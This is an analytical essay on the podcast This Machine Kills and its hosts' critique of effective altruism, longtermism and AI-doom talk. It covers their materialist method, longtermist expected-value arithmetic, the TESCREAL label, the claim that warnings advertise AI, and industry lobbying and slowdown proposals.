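# This Machine Kills' critique of AI safety, effective altruism and existential-risk narratives

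## The podcast, its hosts and the ideas it criticises

This Machine Kills is a left-wing podcast about technology and political economy, the study of how ownership, investment, labour and state power shape one another. Its hosts are Jathan Sadowski, an academic in Melbourne, and Edward Ongweso Jr., a journalist in Brooklyn. Jereme Brown produces it. Since 2022 the hosts have argued that effective altruism, longtermism and warnings of AI catastrophe work as an ideology that serves the technology industry. Ideology here means a set of ideas that makes an existing distribution of power look natural or good, whether or not the people who hold those ideas are sincere.

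The hosts make no claim to neutrality and bill the show as "Agitprop against innovation and capital". Agitprop is political propaganda meant to stir people to act. In the spring of 2023 they released about two episodes a week, one free and one for paying subscribers on Patreon. By 2026 they released about one a week, alternating between free and paid. Free episodes usually run for an hour or more, and the public feed carries a preview of a few minutes for each paid one. By 5 June 2026 the episode numbering had reached 460, but the feed held 483 items because it also includes re-released episodes and announcements. Listener figures are not public, but the show had 225 ratings on Apple Podcasts, averaging 4.7 out of 5.

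AI doom is one of many subjects the podcast covers. The hosts have devoted whole episodes to the political power of American car dealers (264, "Every Dealership a Fiefdom, Every Middleman a Lord", 27 June 2023) and to police surveillance in New York (471, "Breaking the Leviathan", 22 August 2026). They treat AI as they treat these subjects, as a business with owners, customers and a workforce.

### The hosts and their writing

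Sadowski is a senior lecturer in information technology at Monash University. University of California Press published his book *The Mechanic and the Luddite* in January 2025. Kevin Crane, who reviewed it for the socialist site Counterfire, describes it as based on the podcast. This Machine Kills was selling "mech-luddite" shirts by March 2021, so the pairing in the title predates the book. In a long interview with Justin Hendrix about the book, *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism* (2025), Sadowski said that his first book, *Too Smart*, gave readers conclusions, and that he wanted the new book to teach them how to reach their own.

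Much of what the podcast later said about hype appears in early form in Sadowski's essay *Potemkin AI*, published in Real Life. He begins with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770 with a human chess master hidden inside. He argues that many products sold as AI work the same way, with low-paid workers moderating posts, labelling images or transcribing voicemail behind a software front. He calls this Potemkin AI, after the Russian minister who built fake villages to impress Catherine II. He distinguishes it from the familiar complaint about "black boxes", whose makers hide how they work, because the maker of a Potemkin system gives a false account of how it works.

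Sadowski argues that the deception serves profit and power. A start-up that admits to running on human labour has little to offer venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope of very large returns. Their investment funds promises that build the start-up's brand, which then attracts more investment. A police force gains power because people who believe that a machine is constantly watching every camera will behave accordingly, even if analysts are sorting the photographs by hand. In both cases, it matters less whether the system works than whether people believe that it does.

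Sadowski's claim that even dull clickwork was still too advanced for machines is now out of date, since language models do a great deal of it. But his argument did not depend on AI failing. He objected to "the cultural hype and ideological goals" that drive its development. Anyone who thinks that belief in a system's power is worth money will tend to hear a warning about that power as a kind of advertisement, as the hosts did in episode 245 ("Shook Ones (Tech Style)", 7 April 2023).

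In his January 2025 interview with Hendrix, Sadowski gave a broader account of why so much money was going into AI. Owners of capital, he said, have long wanted a "perpetual value machine" that would yield endless surplus value, Marx's term for what workers produce beyond their wages, without needing workers. As evidence, he cited a Goldman Sachs figure of nearly a trillion dollars in expected infrastructure spending, which he thought consumer demand came nowhere near justifying. Later sales could prove him wrong about demand, but his claim about motive could still hold, since owners may want to dispense with labour whether or not customers like the product. He was scornful of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and spoke of the industry promising a "techno cyber God". In both the interview and the essay, he criticised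 the selling of AI and did not discuss longtermism.

Ongweso, a journalist, was a staff writer at Motherboard, the technology section of Vice News, from 2019 to 2023, according to Turbulence Podcast's *Ghost in the Machine*. His work mixes technology criticism with reporting on labour and finance. He writes a newsletter, The Tech Bubble, and in June 2023 he began a column for The Nation, which the hosts discussed in episode 263 ("Running Wild", 22 June 2023). They wrote in the episode notes that the key to good criticism of technology is to use technology "as a way to talk about other things", an approach they called "good old historical materialist analysis".

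### The materialist method

Historical materialism is the view, going back to Marx, that the way a society produces and owns things shapes its politics and ideas more than the other way round. Marxists call production and ownership the base, and politics and ideas the superstructure. The hosts start with the base and work up to the superstructure, as in the episodes of spring 2023.

The hosts first ask who owns a technology, who pays for it and who works under it. In episode 251 ("The Triforce of Corporate Power in AI", 28 April 2023), they and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute traced the dominance of a few AI companies to their advantages in data, computing power and geopolitics. Episode 238 ("Ventures in Capitalist Innovation, Part 1: History and Mechanics", 9 March 2023) is about how venture capital, which has its own peculiar needs, came to decide which technologies get built.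 In episode 258 ("A Writer, Producer, and Robot Walk Into a Mini-Room…", 30 May 2023), the hosts discussed the Hollywood writers' strike and argued that studios' plans for AI followed from "mini-rooms", an existing practice that had already brought gig-economy conditions to television writing. They turn to what people believe about the technology only after asking these questions, and they treat those beliefs largely as effects of how it is owned, funded and worked under.

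Episode 244 ("Using Neuro-Linguistic Programming to Hack Civilization", 4 April 2023) is the clearest case of the method applied to a warning about AI. It is about an opinion essay that the historian Yuval Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin published in the New York Times the previous month. They compared the development of AI to an aeroplane with roughly a 10% chance of crashing, which everyone must board because the engineers insist that it is safe. Spike Art Magazine's *Partially Automated Shithole Capitalism* quotes with distaste their line "We have summoned an alien intelligence."

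Sadowski and Ongweso called the essay "all idealism, no materialism, all superstructure, no base". By idealism they meant treating ideas and stories as the force that moves history. They mocked the notion that an AI could "hack civilization" and raise militant groups just by telling people the right story, and in their title they likened this to neuro-linguistic programming, a self-help technique that its promoters claim can change behaviour through patterns of speech. To a materialist, a story needs someone to pay for it and a way to reach its audience, and the people who hear it already have their own interests. The hosts added, with exasperation, that they had to take the essay seriously anyway, because its authors had "direct lines of influence" to people with political power and capital. This is also a materialist judgement, since it holds that an idea becomes important through the people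 who take it up, whatever its merits.

The charge fits the essay's picture of language as a lever that moves whole societies better than it fits the aeroplane comparison. That comparison is about who decides and who bears the risk, and a materialist has every reason to ask the same thing. The charge also doesn't address the figure of 10%. An account of whom a belief serves can explain why newspapers print it and why rich people fund it, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true.

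A month later, in episode 253 ("The Cold War Origins and Future of Today's AI", 6 May 2023), the hosts discussed an essay by the critic Evgeny Morozov that gave them a fuller model of the alternative. Morozov explains talk of an AI arms race between America and China by tracing particular people, such as the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and the institutions and money around them back to the Cold War. His argument is easier to check than the complaint against Harari, Harris and Raskin, because a reader can find out whether the people and the funding are connected as he says.

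### Luddism

The hosts call themselves Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, but they don't mean that they dislike machines. Sadowski told Hendrix that the original Luddites were skilled craftspeople who chose their targets with care. If two owners kept the same kind of loom in one factory, the Luddites would smash the loom of the owner notorious for underpaying his workers or speeding up their work. Some of the machines they broke had been in use for more than a century, such as the gig mill, which was used to finish cloth. In Sadowski's account, the workers rebelled when owners used familiar machines against them.

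Luddism in the hosts' sense is therefore the refusal of particular machines that serve owners against workers. It follows on from the work of the mechanic, who knows how a machine runs and how to repair it. The Luddite, in the book's words, knows "why the machine was built, whose purposes it serves". Sadowski concludes that a machine does not deserve to exist if its harm is irreparable and nobody can feasibly redesign it. He does not say who should decide this, a gap that matters when the same system hurts some workers and helps others.

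His modern examples of Luddism are mostly mild. He counts an employee who refuses to use Microsoft's Copilot and tells the boss that it costs more and makes the work worse. He also counts Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and made companies delete algorithms built on illegally acquired data. Sadowski describes the crowd that burned a Waymo driverless car in the Bay Area as an outburst, and says that smashing a machine cannot by itself solve a political problem. In episode 455 ("The Anti-Anti-Anti-Data-Centers Social Club", 29 April 2026), the hosts defended refusal against others on the left who had argued for democratic control of AI over a moratorium on data centres. They called the choice between pausing a technology and governing it a false one.

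### The ideas under criticism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its supporters point out that one charity may save many times more lives per dollar than another, and that a donor who cares about the people helped should want to know which.

Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should rank among people's most important moral aims today. Longtermists reason that people born centuries from now will matter as much as people alive today, that there could be a huge number of them, and that some choices made now will affect whether they exist and how well they live.

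An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Common examples are AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. People who study these risks argue that even unlikely ones deserve attention, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

AI safety is research and policy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including through loss of human control. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that many people whom journalists call doomers prefer to call themselves advocates of AI safety. They warn that without more regulation, companies could build systems they cannot control, probably some time after AGI.

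These four things overlap in membership and money, but a person can hold one without the others. Somebody who expects an AI disaster soon needs no theory about future generations to want to prevent it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Most of the people who would die are already alive. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which works on present-day problems, finds both effective altruism and longtermism inadequate as guides to the politics of AI, but it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus. Criticism of longtermist philosophy therefore applies only to safety researchers who rely on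 it, though criticism of who funds the field could apply more widely.

### What is on the record

Several of the episodes that bear most directly on AI hype and AI doom are behind the paywall.

| Episode | Date | Public access | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 237. Kissinger Has Seen the True Face of AI God | 6 March 2023 | 8-minute preview | Henry Kissinger and co-authors on ChatGPT |
| 244. Using Neuro-Linguistic Programming to Hack Civilization | 4 April 2023 | 5-minute preview | Harari, Harris and Raskin |
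| 245. Shook Ones (Tech Style) | 7 April 2023 | Free | AI sellers who say they fear AI |
| 256. The Tescreal Theology | 19 May 2023 | Preview, then free in full from 1 June 2023 | Silicon Valley's "technological theology" |
| 261. The Reality Distortion Field Comes For Us All | 15 June 2023 | 6-minute preview | The technology bubble and stock indices |
| 354. Capital Questions Gen AI | 17 July 2024 | 10-minute preview | Investors' doubts about AI revenue |
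| 447. The Shinji Problem | 3 March 2026 | Free | Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon |
| 457. DC3: The Terraforming | 13 May 2026 | Free | Data centres and effective altruists |
| 458. Seduced by the Slop Tsunami | 20 May 2026 | 4-minute preview | Claims that chatbots are conscious |

The public evidence for the paid episodes of This Machine Kills is mainly their episode notes, which are short, jokey and partly meant to win subscribers. The notes show what the hosts object to, but rarely their reasoning or any concessions they made.

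The hosts can be patient with technical detail, but the systems they examine closely are ones already in use. In episode 247 ("Automated Welfare – the Simple Violence of Complex Machines", 14 April 2023), they went through an investigation of a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, based on access to the model, its training data and its handbooks. Technical alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, is never the main subject in the notes for some seventy episodes from 2023 and from December 2025 to November 2026. The closest they come is the argument over "guardrails" in episode 447, which was about what the American military could do with Anthropic's models. Their criticism is aimed at the way people talk about AI risk and at those who fund that talk.

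## Effective altruism and longtermism as an ideology of the wealthy

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which went on sale on 16 August 2022, brought longtermism to a general readership. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, was one of the founders of effective altruism. He told Publishers Weekly in *Future People Count* (2022) that he began by giving over 10% of his income to global health charities. He gradually became convinced that one of the best ways to do good was to improve the lives of future generations, who get no say in today's decisions. MacAskill doesn't think longtermism's premises are very controversial, but he writes, in a passage Plant quotes in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, that "taking them seriously amounts to a moral revolution".

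The hosts of This Machine Kills responded that same month with episode 185 ("In the Long Term We Are All Dead", August 2022), which they made free in September. They drew on MacAskill's piece in the New York Times, a New Yorker profile of him, and an older essay by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. They argued that these ideas amount to a "rationalist religion" run by zealots, useful idiots and cynics.

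Two of those three groups are sincere, so MacAskill's sincerity doesn't answer the charge. But the list leaves out people who weighed the arguments and found them good, so the charge depends on showing what is wrong with them.

### From charity to ideology

The case against the doctrine runs in four steps:

1. Effective altruists take the present distribution of wealth as given, and ask what one person with money or time should do next.
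2. Their way of calculating leads them to prefer results that a donor can buy and measure to political change, which nobody knows how to price.
3. Longtermists count future people in such numbers that almost any benefit to living people looks small.
4. The doctrine therefore suits the rich, who can feel important without having to give up any power.

The points about wealth, measurement and the number of future people come from Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, which reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued the point about future people at more length in a 2023 Current Affairs conversation, *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*. The hosts themselves add the charge that the movement is a religion, and they sort its believers by motive.

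Srinivasan was reviewing an earlier book by MacAskill, *Doing Good Better* (2015). In one of his examples, a doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a 40-year career, but if she turned the job down, somebody else would probably take it and save most of those people anyway. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to a charity that hands out mosquito nets would save around 580 people over the same 40 years, at MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life, and nobody else would have saved them. Srinivasan writes that for effective altruists "the world is a given", and the calculation works only if everything except one person's choice stays fixed, including the poverty of the poor country and the pay in finance.

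MacAskill did try to quantify the value of a political career. He helped an Oxford student decide whether to stand for Parliament by taking the historical odds of success for students like her, one in thirty, and estimating how much money an average MP influences. He put the expected value of her candidacy at £8 million, enough to justify it. Srinivasan asks what the figure would be for an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Calculating it would require a probability and a value for a society unlike any that has existed. Nathan Robinson, who interviewed Torres, similarly argued that mass movements are hard to fit into the calculation because nobody can measure one member's contribution. He would rather tax everyone on Wall Street than persuade one banker to donate. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) argues that socialism "is the most effective altruism".

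Critics who see longtermism as an ideology of the wealthy can point to its admirers. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* lists Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn among those who have shown interest in longtermist ideas, and quotes Musk calling MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". But a doctrine can appeal to rich people without existing for their benefit, and effective altruism started from the philosopher Peter Singer's uncomfortable argument, made in 1972, that someone who buys luxuries while distant children die is like someone who lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean. MacAskill pledged to give away everything he earned above £20,000. Srinivasan answers that the movement softened Singer's demand into a request for 10% and sold giving as a bargain, which let wealthy donors feel generous rather than accused.

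### The reply on systemic change

Srinivasan concedes a good deal to effective altruism. She sees no reason in principle why effective altruists couldn't support a revolution if it would do the most good, and she notes that Friedrich Engels worked in a Manchester mill to pay for Marx's writing. By 2015 some effective altruists were already campaigning on factory farming and immigration reform under the name of "systemic change". Halfway through MacAskill's book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya. The opening post of *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, on the movement's forum, called her essay some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time and urged members to learn from it.

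Effective altruists can also appeal to marginal impact, the difference that one more pound or one more person makes. Somebody with £1,000 to give cannot pass a wealth tax, but she can buy mosquito nets. If she thinks a campaign for the tax would do more good, then by the same reasoning she should fund the campaign. Robinson replies that effective altruists very seldom reach that conclusion, and he finds their denials unconvincing. Both can be right, because a method that is neutral in principle will still favour whatever its users can measure, and they can run randomised trials on mosquito nets but not on a change of government.

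Effective altruism's work on global health is the best evidence against the idea that the movement has abandoned living people. Alice Crary, a philosophical critic of the movement, writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that it began with poverty in the global South and the treatment of farm animals, and that its groups came to direct more than $400 million a year. In 2020, Open Philanthropy was the only large foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes Open Philanthropy's approach as a portfolio that gives some money to help present people and some to help future ones. Brennan argues that a fruit-picker does better to take the low apples from many trees than to strip one tree bare, even if that tree has the most fruit.

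By 2022 the mix of effective altruist funding was changing. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that millions were going into longtermist projects such as Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Funding a mix of causes shows that donors still care about people alive today, but it doesn't settle how they should divide the money, and longtermists have an argument for spending most of it on the future.

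### The arithmetic of the far future

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make that argument with numbers. They argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today, a bolder claim than the one in MacAskill's book.

They start by estimating how many people are still to come. If humanity never leaves Earth and lasts for about a million years, as a mammal species might, then 10,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each make 100 trillion (10^14) lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, again with 10 billion lives per century.

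If somebody lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, the expected value is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability, or 10^14 × 10^-9 = 100,000 lives. Yet the effort will almost certainly make no difference.

Greaves and MacAskill use mosquito nets as a comparison, which saved a life for about $4,000 in 2020. At that price, saving 100,000 lives costs $400 million, so a donor who accepts the arithmetic should prefer the one-in-a-billion reduction whenever it costs less. Greaves and MacAskill think that reduction costs far less for AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That is a reduction of one in 100,000 for $1 billion, or one in a billion for $100,000.

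Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^14 much too low. Even a slight chance that people settle the galaxy, or that computers come to house conscious beings, pushes the expected number up enormously, and they regard 10^24 as the least that anyone could reasonably believe. Their estimates of the lives that $100 would save in expectation depend heavily on which total the reader accepts:

| Use of $100 | With 10^14 future lives | With 10^18 | With 10^24 |
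|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

For a reader who rules out space settlement and digital minds, the relevant estimate is 10^14 future lives, and at that figure only AI safety work is more cost-effective than bed nets. Yet Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

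Critics who call the probabilities invented have their strongest case here. Greaves and MacAskill also calculate the result if the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001% and $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. The value of $100 then falls from 100 lives to 0.001, and spending the money on bed nets would save 25 times as many lives. They call these numbers together unreasonable, though they grant that this is contentious. For the size of the risk, they can cite a survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5%. They have no comparable support for the claim that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, and their conclusion needs both numbers.

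Another objection is that nobody should bet on tiny chances of enormous benefits, whatever the expected value. Srinivasan objected to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which there are 10^52 possible future lives, so reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion people now. Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill themselves illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone else.

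They answer, first, that anyone who refuses all such gambles must at some point turn down an arbitrarily larger prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds, which also seems irrational. Second, they argue that the probabilities in the AI case are not so small for a whole society. People wear seat belts against risks of about one in a million, while $1 billion spent on AI safety would, on their estimate, have one chance in 100,000 of averting catastrophe. For a single donor with $10,000, the chance falls to one in ten billion, and they are much less sure about that case. *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by Tarsney, finds that the case for longtermism does depend on minute probabilities on some plausible views of the world. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, concludes that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leaves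 open whether a more expansive form is true.

Torres disputes longtermism's premises as well as its probability estimates. Torres argues that we have no idea what the world will be like in a thousand years and should work on problems we understand, such as poverty. Torres also denies that it is a tragedy if happy people never come to exist. Greaves and MacAskill reply that trying to make AI safer is at least more likely to help than to backfire. They add that AI could leave a vast future population living badly, which would be a loss even if it doesn't matter whether that population exists.

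The strongest example for the charge about wealth comes from Torres, who cites a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist. By Torres's account, Beckstead reasoned that saving a life in a rich country does more for the far future than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries are more innovative and productive. The example shows what strictly following longtermist premises can lead to. It is weak evidence of what longtermists do, and Torres acknowledges that a number of them donate to relieve global poverty.

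The hosts mocked this style of reasoning in episode 458 ("Seduced by the Slop Tsunami", 20 May 2026), comparing people who hedge their bets on whether chatbots are conscious to Pascal, who argued for belief in God as a wager. They advised always saying "Prove it" first. That is sound advice about a machine that someone is selling today, but it works less well for a danger, which may not be proven until an accident happens.

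### One theology for doomers and accelerationists

The following year, the hosts returned to the charge of religion from episode 185 in episode 256 ("The Tescreal Theology", 19 May 2023). The episode took up TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined with Torres for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists here are members of the community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who try to reason and decide better. On the page for their DAIR paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres say they set out to explain how AGI became a dominant goal. The paper's subtitle links that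 goal to eugenics.

The hosts called the mixture a "technological theology". In episode 295 ("Accelerate the Eschaton", 8 November 2023), whose title refers to the end of the world in Christian teaching, they turned to its most optimistic branch, effective accelerationism. Its supporters want AI development to go as fast as possible. Techdirt's *effective altruism* names Guillaume Verdon as a leader and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as a supporter, and sums up their message as "accelerate or die". In episode 302 ("God is the Machine", 7 December 2023), the hosts went back over 70 years of AI history and found in it a millenarian streak, a belief that a total transformation of the world is near.

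The hosts group people who fear that AI will kill everyone with people who are eager for it, despite their apparent opposition, because they see shared origins and politics in the two camps. In the notes for episode 295, they connected accelerationism to singularitarianism and proposed to strip away the branding and look at "the material politics at their core". Molly White makes a similar case in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which treats effective altruism and accelerationism together. In a passage quoted in a MetaFilter discussion of the piece, she finds it telling that Silicon Valley's deep philosophies all happen to make their followers very rich.

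Brennan, who objects to the acronym, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI is among the technologies that will determine that future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose views would look nearly identical to a medieval peasant. But they disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. The hosts allowed for some of this variety when they wrote that the theology had taken hold "in various ways, different degrees, and over time".

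As materialists, the hosts ask who gains from a doctrine, so this disagreement should matter a great deal to them. An indefinite halt would wipe out much of the value of investments that Andreessen's programme would protect. If two doctrines would have opposite effects on the owners of AI companies, their shared origins are a poor guide to their politics.

Effective altruism does have roots in circles that were already discussing AGI, as Crary (2026) argues in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*. Toby Ord, who founded the movement with MacAskill, was working with Bostrom by 2006, and Yudkowsky had posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement took that name. This corrects the common account that the movement began with charity and only later took up AI. Neither this history nor the comparison with religion has any bearing on whether AI is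 dangerous. On religion, Brennan remarks that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it.

In *The Tech Bubble*, Ongweso likens AI hype to the medieval Church's trade in indulgences, which believers bought to reduce the punishment for their sins. This version of the comparison fits the podcast's materialism better because it is about who sells the promise and who pays for it. A critic can investigate both without deciding whether the believers are foolish.

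### Data centres as a strategy game

In episode 457 ("DC3: The Terraforming", 13 May 2026), the hosts applied their criticism of effective altruism to a dispute over land. The episode, their third in a row on data centres, included the case of a huge data centre planned beside the Great Salt Lake in Utah, with its own gas power plant. The hosts accused the industry of using "counterinsurgency tactics" against local opponents. They also accused effective altruists of treating such projects like 4X strategy games, in which a player looks down on a map and builds an empire by exploring, expanding, exploiting and exterminating. The notes name no effective altruists, so readers cannot check whom the accusation fits.

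The image resembles a complaint in Srinivasan's essay. She objects that MacAskill tries to judge from "the point of view of the universe", a phrase of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, when people can only act from their own. An effective altruist could answer that a careful calculation would include the effects on residents' water, air and electricity bills. But the residents could still have no vote on whether to build.

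## Whether talk of AI doom advertises AI and hides present harms

Critics of AI doom often make two accusations together. The marketing claim is that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI's power and so benefit the companies that sell it. The distraction claim is that a focus on future catastrophe draws attention and policy away from present harms. The two claims need different evidence, because a warning could help sell software without distracting anyone from the harms of welfare algorithms, and it could crowd out other subjects even if it drove customers away.

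### Fear as a sales pitch

In March 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told ABC News that he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company was selling. Brian Merchant, then the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times, offered an explanation in a 31 March column headed "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". This Machine Kills based episode 245 ("Shook Ones (Tech Style)", 7 April 2023) on that column and another of Merchant's. The hosts compared AI executives to Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, and called their fear "a marketing strategy for their own power" and for their unique ability to control it.

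The people who make and sell AI keep calling it dangerous, and the argument is that these warnings benefit them. A product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so businesses that believe the warnings will worry about being left without it. Governments that believe them will want advice from the few people who understand the technology, and those people work for the AI companies. Critics can therefore explain why the companies give these warnings without assuming the warnings are true.

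The remark in brackets is essential to the argument, because danger alone is a poor sales pitch. Merchant answered that a company loses little by frightening customers when it is selling fearsome power. That is plausible when the customer is an employer who hopes to replace staff, but less so when it is a hospital or a bank that would be liable if something went wrong.

The hosts had already mocked this tone in episode 237 ("Kissinger Has Seen the True Face of AI God", 6 March 2023). Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher had written in the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT heralded an intellectual revolution. The hosts found the article reverent, though tempered by "vague warnings of risk and responsibility", which on their reading make the praise sound sober.

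Episode 261 ("The Reality Distortion Field Comes For Us All", 15 June 2023) bears on the claim less directly. Its notes link to an article questioning the purpose of that spring's open letters about AI, one of which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The hosts themselves discussed the stock market, where a handful of technology companies had grown so large that they distorted the main share indices. Investors who track those indices had trillions of dollars at stake. In such a market, belief in AI's power supports the value of these investors' savings, even if they have never bought an AI product.

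### Warnings that sell nothing

The fear of AI doom predates the AI industry. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control. *The AI Doomers* (2025) traces the present movement to the Extropians of the 1980s and to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greenberg (2026) interviewed Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* Bourgon joined the institute in 2012, three years before OpenAI existed. The idea can't have come from a wish to sell chatbots, though that wish might explain why executives took it up.

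Some people who warn of AI doom have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer and a professor in Montreal, went further in October 2026 with an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The month before, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses Nate Soares's proposal that America, China and other countries join to stop superintelligence. Soares has a bestseller to promote, but a government that followed his advice would close the market in which AI companies hope to sell.

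A materialist can answer that warning about AI doom brings fame and grants even to people outside the companies. But critics earn a living from their views too, and if having an audience were enough to discredit a view, it would discredit podcasters' views as well. Casey Newton and Kevin Roose see self-interest in both sceptics of language models and accelerationists, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026).

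### What the companies lobby for

Lobbying is better evidence of what companies want than interviews are, because it costs money. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

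The hosts have followed the industry's political spending. In episode 376, "Silicon Valley's Political Machine", they discussed an October 2024 New Yorker investigation into technology companies' networks of influence. It covered a pro-cryptocurrency super PAC (a fund that may spend without limit on elections) with $170 million. They also discussed Chris Lehane, a strategist who had worked for Airbnb and Coinbase before OpenAI. In episode 421, "To AGI, or Not to AGI, That is the Question" (3 September 2025), the hosts discussed a new super PAC with $100 million for pro-AI politics, whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

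In episode 421, the hosts sorted the AI industry's boosters by what they want. Some worship AGI and treat every other goal as an obstacle, some want to put existing systems to everyday economic use, and some see AI as a fight with China. The hosts joked that Schmidt held all three positions at once in different op-eds. The scheme leaves out people who want to stop AI, which is reasonable since it only classifies boosters, but it means the hosts were describing an industry whose major political spending supported faster AI development.

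This record weakens the simplest form of the marketing claim, because companies that expected fear to bring them customers and friendly rules would have little reason to spend so much on keeping regulators away. But a company can gain from general talk of danger and still fight any law that acts on it, as OpenAI did in 2023 and 2024. If this subtler version of the claim is right, executives would describe the risk in strong terms but ask governments to do little about it.

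Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fitted that pattern early in 2026. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* complains that he warned of a catastrophe for civilisation while making proposals that "read like they were written for a different world". Amodei wanted to address the risk of losing control of AI by starting with transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for stricter rules later. There is a reasonable argument for that order, since a badly drafted law is hard to undo, but starting with transparency also put little burden on Anthropic.

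### The calls to slow down

By the autumn, people in the AI industry were asking for measures that would restrict it more. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Wright (2026) and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, discussed whether this request was too small. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with the backing of Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei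 still opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when firms shape, for their own benefit, the rules meant to restrain them. The podcast's hosts share Sacks's suspicion, though they agree with him on almost nothing else in politics.

A company worth hundreds of billions can afford the plan's risk assessments and resident evaluators, while a small rival may not be able to, so the charge has some force here unless the law exempts small developers. A power to block training fits the charge less well, because the government would be most likely to use it against whoever was training the strongest model. The waiting period would delay the leader's next product, but it might also preserve the leader's position if every competitor had to wait as well.

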